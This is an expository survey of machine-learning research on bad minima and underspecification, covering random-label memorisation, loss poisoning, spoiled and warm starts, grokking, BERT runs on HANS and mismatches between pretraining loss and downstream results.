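A few extra units were enough to give a network zero loss on the four points and a false peak at x = 50, and large networks can represent far more solutions like that. Many researchers believe that bad minima, which fit the training data but generalise poorly, exist almost everywhere in a large network's loss landscape, but that ordinary training ends at good ones anyway. Experiments leave little doubt that bad minima exist and that SGD can reach them. It is less certain how reliably ordinary training avoids them, because researchers mostly produced them on purpose.

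### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. The images then carry no information about their labels, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising them. An Inception image classifier with 1.6 million parameters still matched the labels of all 50,000 training images, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.8% on the test images. Random labels lengthened training by only a small factor.

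A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network could also fit pictures of pure noise, and its loss started falling sooner on them than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do, and so are easier to tell apart.

They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n examples if it has 2n + d parameters, where d is the number of input values. The network first combines the d inputs into a single number, so that the examples lie at different positions on a line, and then uses one unit per example. For instance, if three examples lie at 1, 2 and 3 and have targets of 1, −1 and 1, ReLU(x) fits the first. Adding −3 ReLU(x − 1) corrects the second (2 − 3 = −1) and doesn't change the first, because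 the new unit outputs zero there. Adding 4 ReLU(x − 2) corrects the third (3 − 6 + 4 = 1). The procedure works whether or not the targets follow any pattern.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, explains why these results were a problem for the classical theory of learning. That theory attributes good generalisation to a model class too simple to fit noise. Such a class would have high training error on random labels, but the networks had almost none, so their class is not simple. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are true. A perfect training score alone is therefore no evidence of good test accuracy, and the explanation for good generalisation has to involve the data or the way training picks a solution.

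Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network that fits a mixture also fits the correctly labelled images in it, so for those images alone it is a solution with perfect training accuracy and poor generalisation. This is evidence that bad minima exist for true labels, which training on purely random labels doesn't provide because no solution could generalise from them.

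Many such solutions exist. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compared networks that had started from different weights and memorised the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones, so the starting weights affected which solution training reached.

### Poisoning the loss

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a similar idea to search for bad minima directly. They took extra labelled examples from the same source as the training data, called these the poison set, and trained the network to get them wrong. If p is the probability that the network gives to an example's correct label, the loss is:

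(1 − β) × (average of −log p over the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set)

The poison factor β is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set. When p is 0.99, a training example contributes about 0.01 to its average and a poison example about 4.6. When p is 0.01, these figures swap. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero. The first term is the ordinary training loss, so the resulting weights also minimise that loss, even though the network fails on new examples.

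They tried this on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that comes with 531,000 extra images. Two ResNet-18 networks with the same starting weights and settings, apart from β, both reached 100% training accuracy. The one trained normally classified 97.1% of the test images correctly, and the poisoned one classified 28.2% correctly.

A second experiment used the swiss roll, a small two-class problem in which the classes coil around each other. Huang and colleagues saved the weights after every tenth epoch of an ordinary run and started poisoned training from each saved point. Each time, they found a bad minimum nearby, with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended with 98.5% test accuracy. They plotted the minima in a two-dimensional projection that does not preserve distances, so the plot shows only roughly how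 close the bad minima are.

Having many parameters does not explain why the ordinary run succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a linear model with 298,369 parameters, which used products of pixel values as extra inputs, fitted the training set perfectly but got only 49% of the test images right. A ResNet-18 with slightly fewer parameters got 92%. Huang and colleagues also trained another image network with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients, and every resulting network generalised far better than the linear model. They measured much larger basins around good minima than around poisoned ones, and concluded that the shape of the landscape matters more than the choice of method.

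Poisoning shows that bad minima exist, and probably that they lie close to the path of ordinary training. It is little evidence of how often training would find one without poisoning. The poisoned loss rewards wrong answers on extra labelled images, and a search guided in this way could find solutions that are extremely rare.

### Starting from memorised labels

Liu and colleagues found bad minima with much less help. The network that got only 56.0% of CIFAR-10's test images right came from the following procedure:

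1. Make several copies of each training image, blank out a random part of each copy and give each copy a random label.
2. Train the network on these copies from an ordinary random start until it fits them.
3. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

The final stage uses plain SGD on the ordinary loss, so nothing in it rewards wrong answers. Constructing the bad initialization doesn't require the true labels. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of network on four image datasets. Test accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest drop on CIFAR-100. It fell further when they used a larger number of randomly labelled copies.

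They also measured how far the weights moved, dividing the distance by the size of the final weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this relative distance was 0.95 from a random start to a solution for the true labels and 0.87 from a random start to memorised random labels, but only 0.21 from the memorised labels to a solution for the true labels. SGD apparently changed the memorising network just enough to fit the true labels and kept much of what made it generalise badly. A toy problem with two well-separated clouds of points showed a similar effect. Training from an ordinary start produced a boundary that ran cleanly between the clouds, but a network first trained on random labels kept a twisted boundary that passed close to many of the points.

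In a second set of runs, Liu and colleagues added three common techniques to the final stage: data augmentation, weight decay and momentum. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, here randomly cropped and flipped. Weight decay, which they call ℓ2 regularisation, penalises large weights. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for most of the combinations they tried. Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case.

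| Training on true labels | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three, the distance figure for the bad start rose from 0.21 to 12.4, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training had escaped to a distant part of the landscape. But the distance is divided by the size of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. A ratio of 12.4 requires starting weights at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones, so most of the movement could be shrinkage. The recovery in test accuracy does not depend on this measure.

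Liu and colleagues concluded that SGD's bias towards simple solutions is too weak to overcome a bad starting point, and that explicit regularisation matters far more than people had thought. In their view, regularisation helps choose between solutions that already fit the data, and it also penalises complicated solutions that fit badly. This changes the loss landscape far from any minimum and makes good solutions easier to find.

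The momentum result doesn't fit this conclusion well. Momentum doesn't penalise complicated solutions, yet on its own it almost removed the effect of the bad start. It also did better than weight decay alone, whose results varied a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues accept that unusual or very large learning rates might let plain SGD escape too. So the table is good evidence that plain SGD with a standard schedule needs help to escape a bad start, but weaker evidence that the help has to be regularisation.

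Liu and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, who wrote that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Augmentation and weight decay together raised Zhang and colleagues' Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%, and weight decay did not stop it from memorising random labels. But the two results concern different starting points. For Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18, the same two techniques added about 10 percentage points from an ordinary start and 38 from the spoiled one, so how much they matter in practice depends partly on how often training begins from a similarly spoiled start.

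Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) independently rewrote the experiment in different software, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and confirmed the main result that the bad start severely damages test accuracy. They did not reproduce the original results on path norms, which are measures of a network's complexity. They also objected to the phrase "bad global minima", because perfect training accuracy doesn't prove that the loss is as low as possible. This objection is fair, since cross-entropy can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly.

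### Why plain SGD stays near a bad solution

Once a network fits every training example, every example's gradient is close to zero. The random differences between batches that otherwise move the weights around then almost disappear, so SGD has nothing to move it away from that solution. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tried to keep the weights moving by flipping each label at random with probability 0.2 during training, so that the memorised answers are always wrong for some examples.

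The test began from a ResNet-18, produced with Liu and colleagues' method, that fitted CIFAR-10's training set but had only 48% test accuracy. Training with flipped labels brought its test accuracy to within one percentage point of that of ordinary SGD from a random start, without data augmentation or weight decay. When training began from a less bad solution, with 76% test accuracy, the result matched ordinary SGD.

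Noise also helped in an earlier experiment without a spoiled start. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) trained networks on data in which 25% or 50% of the labels were random, until they had memorised at least 99.9% of the random labels. The networks trained with a larger learning rate relative to the batch size, which makes SGD noisier, did better on new examples. Noise from several sources can therefore have the effect that Liu and colleagues attributed mainly to regularisation, although one could reasonably call deliberate label flipping explicit regularisation too.

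### When random labels help later training

These results appear to conflict with *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), in which Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that training on random labels first often makes later training faster. They trained networks on randomly labelled images and then on a separate set of images with real or random labels. After the first stage, they scaled the weights back to their original size, because larger weights alone can change the speed of training.

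The speed-up comes mostly from the early layers. Maennel and colleagues proved that, with random labels and normally distributed inputs, the first layer's weights line up with the main directions in which the inputs vary. They observed the same alignment in experiments on real images, with both random and real labels. In a simple network, drawing fresh first-layer weights with these statistics reproduced nearly all the speed-up, so the useful part was general information about images.

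In other runs, with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, training in the second stage was slower than training from a fresh start. Units in the later layers had specialised in the first set of labels, and after the switch many responded to almost no images, which left the network with less usable capacity. Widening the layers reduced the problem.

Most of the conflict disappears once training speed and test accuracy are separated. The positive effect that Maennel and colleagues describe is faster training. In their opening example with real labels, final test accuracy was lower after random-label training whether the second stage was faster or slower, though they did not investigate why. Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Setbacks*, contrasted the two papers and used simple models to study when the spoiled start leads to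 poor generalisation. Their candidate explanations include the quality of the network's learned features and complex structure in the data.

The length of the first stage also matters. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), a small network that spent more epochs on randomly labelled digits had a higher test error after 200 epochs on the true labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that starting with random labels could also harm networks trained by plain SGD to resist images altered to fool them.

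### Bad starts in ordinary practice

People don't normally train a classifier on random labels first, but they often continue training an old model when new data arrive. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, showed that this "warm start" can also lead to worse solutions. They trained a ResNet-18 to convergence on half of the CIFAR-10 training data, then continued on all of it, using correct labels throughout.

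With plain SGD, the warm-started network classified 51.7% of held-out images correctly, compared with 56.2% for a network trained from scratch on all the data. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Warm-starting did not reduce training accuracy. Even a few epochs on half the data were enough to lower held-out accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, was hardly affected, so the harm seems to depend on there being many different solutions that training can reach.

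Weight decay narrowed the gap but did not close it. Some larger learning rates closed it, but training then took about as long as from scratch, and the final weights had little correlation with the starting weights. Ash and Adams found a faster remedy, which is to multiply all the old weights by a number below one and add a little random noise before continuing. In a ReLU network without biases or batch normalisation (a common rescaling step), shrinking the weights leaves every classification unchanged but makes the network less confident. Images it has already learned then produce larger gradients, closer in size to those from new images.

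Ash and Adams did not use data augmentation, but *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that it brought warm-started networks close to the performance of networks trained from scratch, much as it helped with Liu and colleagues' spoiled start.

Warm starts are better evidence than poisoning about what happens in normal use, because nobody is trying to produce a bad solution. They also suggest that the problem is milder when it arises naturally. The warm start lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 29 for the random-label start. The comparison is loose because the baseline networks differed a lot in accuracy.

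### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training data from an ordinary random start and only begins to generalise a very long time later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this behaviour its name and reported it in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network trained on half the equations and had to fill in the rest, with each number presented as an arbitrary symbol.

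Training accuracy was almost perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. The model showed very little generalisation before step 100,000, and its accuracy on the unseen equations became nearly perfect only at close to a million steps. Someone who had stopped at step 10,000 would have reported a bad minimum, but it was not strictly one, because training eventually left it without any change to the data or the settings.

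For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training equations but did not generalise within the allowed number of steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. More steps might have helped, but an ordinary start still led to a solution with perfect training accuracy and no useful test accuracy. Whether training avoids bad minima therefore depends partly on the task, and most of the evidence that it does comes from images.

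In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay between memorising and generalising in grokking to competition between two mechanisms in the network, one for each. Larger weights lower cross-entropy by making the network more confident in its correct answers, but weight decay penalises them. The combined loss is therefore lowest when the network relies mostly on the mechanism that gives more confidence for the same size of weights. If that is the generalising mechanism but it is slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

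A memorising mechanism has to store something more for each new training example, whereas a general rule does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical amount of training data, below which memorising is the more efficient option. They confirmed two consequences:

- A network that had already learned the rule went back to memorising, with low test accuracy, when they continued training it on a small enough part of the data.
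- Near the critical amount, a network improved late but only partly, reaching 83% test accuracy.

These results are impressive because few theories about minima have predicted new behaviour in advance. They also show that with too little data, a good solution can be the unstable one. However, the explanation relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues' million-step run did not use, so something else must have favoured the general rule there.

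In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) put more emphasis on the size of the weights. Training loss is typically low for all large enough weights, while test loss is low only in a middle range, so plotting them against weight size gives an L and a U. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data while test loss is still high, and its weights may then take a long time to shrink into the middle range. Liu et al. used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

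Shrinking the weights does not seem to be essential, though. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly rescaled a network's weights to keep their overall size roughly constant, and it still generalised quickly if the learning rate was high enough. They argue that what matters is the size of each step relative to the weights, because only large relative steps replace the features that the network used for memorising. Weight decay would then help by shrinking the weights, which makes the same step relatively larger. Large steps are not sufficient on their own, because when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, the network with constant-size weights no longer generalised until they also applied weight decay to the normalisation's own scale parameters.

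The same idea may explain warm starts. Lyle and colleagues controlled the size of the weights and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived, which closed the gap between warm-started and fresh networks on CIFAR-10. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) also attributes persistent memorisation to slow movement. It finds that the gradients weaken once the training loss has dropped, so the weights stay in a memorising region even though better solutions are within reach.

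No single mechanism is likely to explain every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar late drop in test error in a linear network that could not memorise its training data, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena.

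Researchers can predict the delay before generalisation better than they can explain it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay as the result of a race between memorising and generalising. On a fixed data set, the smallest models neither memorised nor generalised, larger ones generalised without delay, and only those large enough to memorise first grokked. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) fitted a formula to 384 combinations of settings for small networks on modular arithmetic. Doubling the training data cut the time to generalisation by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2.

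## The view that training regularly ends in solutions that fail on other measures

An ordinary test set would have revealed the problem with the bad solutions in the last section. Some researchers worry more about models that pass this check. They think training regularly ends in solutions that fit the training data and do well on new data from the same source, but fail on some other measure that matters in use.

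D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This is harmless if the models also behave alike in use, but if they don't, a procedure that selects only on the test score will pick one arbitrarily, even when another would work better in use.

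### Two features that agree in training

A model with two weights can show the problem. Suppose it predicts a target y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both features equal the target throughout the training data. The prediction is then (w₁ + w₂)y, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. These solutions form a line, and they all make the same predictions on a test set from the same source because the features are equal there too.

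Suppose the first feature still equals the target when the model is used, but the second has become independent noise, z. A solution on the line then has error y − w₁y − w₂z, which equals w₂(y − z) because 1 − w₁ = w₂. If y and z both have mean zero and variance 1, the average squared error is 2(w₂)².

The starting weights determine which point on the line gradient descent reaches. The slope of the training loss is the same for both weights, so every step adds the same amount to each and the difference between them never changes.

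| Starting weights | Final weights | Training and test error | Error once the second feature is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | (0.65, 0.35) | 0 | 0.245 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0 | 0.845 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so the last solution is worse than having no model.

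Some common remedies make the outcome more consistent but not correct. A little weight decay favours the smallest weights that fit the data, which are close to (0.5, 0.5) wherever training starts. Averaging many runs with starting points scattered evenly around zero gives about the same answer. The best solution is (1, 0), but choosing it requires knowing that the second feature is unreliable, which the training data doesn't show.

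### Failures that the data force

A model can also rely on the wrong feature because doing so lowers its training loss. In the example, suppose the first feature equals the target plus noise of variance 0.25, while the second still equals the target. The training loss becomes (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25(w₁)², which has a single minimum at (0, 1). Every run now ends at this solution, which fails worst when the second feature turns into noise. The safer solution (1, 0) has a training loss of 0.25.

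D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give an example from medical imaging. Winkler and others reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. The ink was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what people want the model to use. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model would have to use the ink to reach the lowest possible test error. In practice, the model would help make the diagnosis, so there would be no ink to rely on.

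Structural failures and underspecification need different remedies. Removing a structural failure requires different data or some loss of test accuracy. An underspecified procedure can already produce a better model with the same test score, so adding a requirement should not lower that score.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failures from underspecification by retraining. They argue that a structural failure should recur in every run, whereas underspecification makes runs differ. Differences between runs are good evidence of underspecification, but a consistent failure is weaker evidence against it. In the first version of the example, for instance, every run from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), although (1, 0) fits just as well.

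### The case studies of 2020

D'Amour and colleagues began with an epidemic model with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second. In their simulation, the value of D at which gradient descent started determined the forecast.

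They then tested whether ordinary neural networks have the same problem. They trained the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. The seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the models tied on the usual test set, the researchers compared them on stress tests, which are evaluations that each probe one kind of behaviour.

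For images, they trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. The stress tests used digitally degraded versions of the test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

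| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do well on the pixelated ones. Still, the seed had a much smaller effect than the model. Moving from ResNet-50 to BiT raised accuracy on pixelated images by 36 percentage points. On ObjectNet, the copies hardly differed.

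Stronger evidence comes from fifteen networks trained to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The networks used three kinds of recurrent unit, with five random seeds each, and had similar scores on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between networks, even though neither change has much to do with a patient's kidneys. Two networks that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, which suggests that the networks did not need to rely on it.

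The researchers also trained five copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task. The researchers also measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics, and these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A model could therefore be accurate without relying strongly on gender.

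The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test set, and the smaller number of those photographs probably does not explain this (p = 0.007). Ten networks for skin conditions also varied in accuracy on particular skin types, but sampling noise could account for most of that variation. Only one of the four skin types tested had more variation than expected from noise (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising.

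The problem also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different variant from each group. The models had similar errors on British test data, but these errors were only weakly correlated with their errors on people of other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

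These studies support the claim that underspecification is common, but its effect varies greatly in size. The researchers argue that they probably underestimated it, because they mostly changed only the random seed, while people working on real projects also choose between many settings that give similar test scores.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen had already found a more dramatic example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

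On ordinary test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs built to catch models that rely on crude rules. One such rule is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The rule often works on MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

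Some variation between runs is always luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that test error across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller standard version of BERT on another task had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, and estimates that this would have been only 0.21 points with unlimited test examples. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation was real. Luck may account for part of the 1.2-point range on MNLI, but it can't plausibly explain the 66-point range on the swapped pairs.

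McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach. A 2022 study by Juneja and others, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), gives this some support. It grouped the same 100 models by whether paths of low loss could join them, which gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on HANS pairs with overlapping words. The models that used word order and those that mostly ignored it apparently lay in separate basins.

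D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five larger BERT models, fine-tuning each 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07. The pretraining seed also had a clear effect on several other stress tests, so fine-tuning was not the only source of the variation.

Underspecification explains the variation among McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs better than it explains their low scores on the swapped pairs. Even the best run did only modestly better than guessing on those pairs. Training with more seeds would probably not have produced a model that handled them well, and McCoy and colleagues thought that models might need stronger built-in preferences.

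### Different optimisers, similar errors

Recent work has compared training methods as well as seeds. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for stocks in the S&P 500 index. They combined four kinds of network with the optimisers SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer method that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. They trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times and tested it on 564,795 held-out observations. After correction for multiple comparisons, 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations had statistically indistinguishable errors.

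Cortesi and colleagues gave different optimisers the same starting weights and order of examples to separate the optimiser's effect from chance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with a single optimiser. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecasting error, but the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of that typical error.

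When the target is noisy, models can make different forecasts and still score close to the best achievable. Suppose the best achievable forecast has a typical error of 1, one model is always 0.08 above that forecast, and another is always 0.08 below it. Their forecasts differ by 0.16, but both models have a typical error of √(1 + 0.08²), or about 1.003, which is only slightly above the best achievable.

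The differences affected decisions when the researchers used the forecasts to build portfolios. The amount of buying and selling varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs, so an investor's trading costs would vary too. However, a simple linear model that used averages over several time spans had a lower error than any of the networks. Networks may improve little on simpler models when forecasting volatility from past volatility, which would make them more likely to tie on error than in tasks such as recognising images.

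A method that is better at minimising the training loss can give a worse model. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a version of L-BFGS, which uses an estimate of the curvature to choose its steps. They trained four small networks on handwritten digits, using 75 random starts for each method and keeping the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD in all four networks, but in three of them it also overfitted, with the loss on test images rising sharply as training went on.

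When Yu and Morozov instead stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well. The L-BFGS solutions still tended to have larger weights, and in three of the four networks higher loss barriers separated them from each other. This is weaker evidence for the view than the BERT results because it concerns the models' weights, and the experiment did not test whether these models behaved differently on other data. Networks that differ only in the order of their units can also have weights that are far apart.

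An average can also hide which examples a model gets wrong. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with variants of Adam that differ in how strongly they rescale each weight's step. Stronger rescaling lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the worst-fitted ones, and it changed which images were fitted worst.

### Good fits with the optimum in the wrong place

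People often use a model to choose an action, which places different demands on it than prediction does. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) studied this in a simulated vinyl acetate plant. The plant's profit depends on settings such as temperature and feed rates, and a search found only one best combination. The researchers trained networks to predict the concentrations of chemicals in the reactor, then searched for the settings that would be most profitable if the networks were right.

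The researchers trained 20 copies each of two kinds of model from different random starts. The first kind kept the known physics and used networks only for the reaction rates, and the second used a network for the whole reactor. The copies fitted the validation data well and made almost identical predictions, so the usual checks revealed no problem. But the models had many false optima. When the researchers applied the recommended settings to the simulated plant, the worst case lost just over 30% of the best possible profit with the first kind of model and over 50% with the second.

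The training data covered the whole range of settings the search could choose from, so the models were not extrapolating. The data also contained enough information to find the optimum. A model with the right formulas for the reaction rates, fitted to about 0.25% of the data, lost at most 1.28% of the profit, even with noisy measurements.

A model can predict a function's height accurately and still get its slope badly wrong, and the location of an optimum depends on the slope. Suppose the true profit is −x², which peaks at zero, and a model predicts −x² + 0.01 sin(100x). The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope of the sine term ranges from −1 to 1, so it can cancel the true slope of −2x anywhere between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The model therefore has false peaks throughout that range, and a search that stops near either end loses about 0.25 in profit, which is 25 times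 the largest prediction error.

Dake and colleagues also tried starting from a good solution. Networks trained directly on the reaction rates, which a real plant can't usually measure, recovered the right optimum. Training these networks further on noise-free concentrations moved them away from it. Adam caused most of the drift, and switching to L-BFGS afterwards only partly repaired it. A smaller learning rate reduced the drift, but this only preserved a solution the researchers had supplied.

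These results are a strong warning against relying on good fits, but they are not a clean case of underspecification, because validation error differed somewhat between the kinds of model. The reported error was about 0.7% for the networks trained on reaction rates, 1.5% to 2.2% for the other models with known physics, and 4.8% for those without. It ranked the groups in roughly the right order. But an engineer would have accepted all of the models, and copies within a group had similar errors but very different profits.

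### Language models with similar pretraining loss

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it further for particular uses. They often choose pretraining settings by the loss on held-out text, assuming that a lower loss will also give a better final model.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* by pretraining models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuning them. The table shows which of the values they tried gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average results on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

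| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the setting with the lowest pretraining loss did not produce the best model after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay makes a model easier to adapt, partly by reducing overfitting and making the model's internal features easier to separate linearly.

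It is unclear how much this matters for today's largest models. The two settings matched for the largest model in the study, which had only 4 billion parameters, and developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Also, the study measures how well models learn new tasks, and two models could differ in this but be equally good at every task before fine-tuning.

For models used without further training, the loss seems to be a better guide to performance on other tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared different kinds of language model, including transformers and Mamba, an alternative architecture. It found that setups with similar losses on the same pretraining data also had similar losses on many other tasks. The choice of pretraining data mattered much more than the architecture, so models with equally low losses on different collections of text may still get different results.

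Loss tracks accuracy less closely on individual benchmarks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight models with about 150 million parameters on five benchmarks. All seven models trained on altered copies of the text had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline, but the rankings by loss and by accuracy did not match exactly. The paper treats accuracies at that size as too noisy for fine distinctions, so some mismatches between loss and usefulness are probably measurement error. Larger mismatches are more likely when the later task involves very different data, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes in its discussion of earlier research.

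### Test accuracy and accuracy under shift

The main reply to D'Amour and colleagues is that models with better test accuracy usually do better under distribution shift too. In their own results, for example, BiT was 10 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and more accurate on every stress test in the table, by 12 to 42 points. If this pattern is general, raising test accuracy is a reasonable way to get models that work well in use.

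Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) dispute this in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They argue that test accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose a model for different conditions without further assumptions about how those conditions will differ. The two-feature example proves them right in principle, since every solution on the line has the same test error. But the example shows only that the problem is possible, and is little evidence of how often it arises with real data.

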